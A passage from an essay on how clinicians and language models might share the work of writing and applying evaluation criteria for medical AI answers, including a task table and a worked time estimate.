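Criteria written by a company's own model also lack independence, because the company is in effect setting the standard for its own product. The model may also have the same blind spots when it writes criteria as when it answers patients. If it doesn't ask patients about kidney disease, it may also leave that question out of the criteria, and its answers would then score well despite the omission. Using a model from another company should help, though models with similar training data may share some of these gaps.

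### Dividing the work

If Singhal is right that models can apply criteria as well as physicians can, this weakens the case for clinicians as labellers more than the case for clinicians as co-designers. Scoring would be the easiest part of their work to hand over, and a team could use the hours saved for decisions about goals and criteria. The scarcity of expert time, usually an argument for keeping clinicians as labellers, would then be a reason to involve them earlier.

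The results support handing over some tasks more than others.

| Task | Who could do it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Checking medical claims against guidelines | A model, with clinicians reviewing its findings | Used in the evidence-traceable benchmark, but not compared with clinicians working without a model |
| Fitting agreed templates to individual patients | A model, with specialists reviewing the criteria | Used in the cancer-care benchmark |
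| Drafting criteria for a new question | A model and clinicians, separately at first | The six-step system covered about half of physicians' requirements; working separately is inference |
| Scoring answers | An LLM judge, with clinicians checking a sample | Good overall agreement, but a larger gap on safety, and judges in Rwanda missed biases that local doctors noticed |
| Setting the goal, settling conflicts between aims and choosing a pass mark | Clinicians, technical staff and patients | An argument about authority, which none of these experiments tests |

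Drafting is the least settled of these tasks. Clinicians who see a model's draft first may only tidy it up, as the educators did with their developers' draft. A team with 200 questions could ask a clinician to write criteria for 20 of them without seeing the model's draft, then compare the two. If the model keeps missing the same kind of criterion, the team could write a template for that kind before the model drafts the other 180. At the ten minutes a question that the dietitians had, the clinician would spend a little over three hours writing, instead of 33 hours for all 200 questions. Some of the time saved could go into reviewing the model's drafts.
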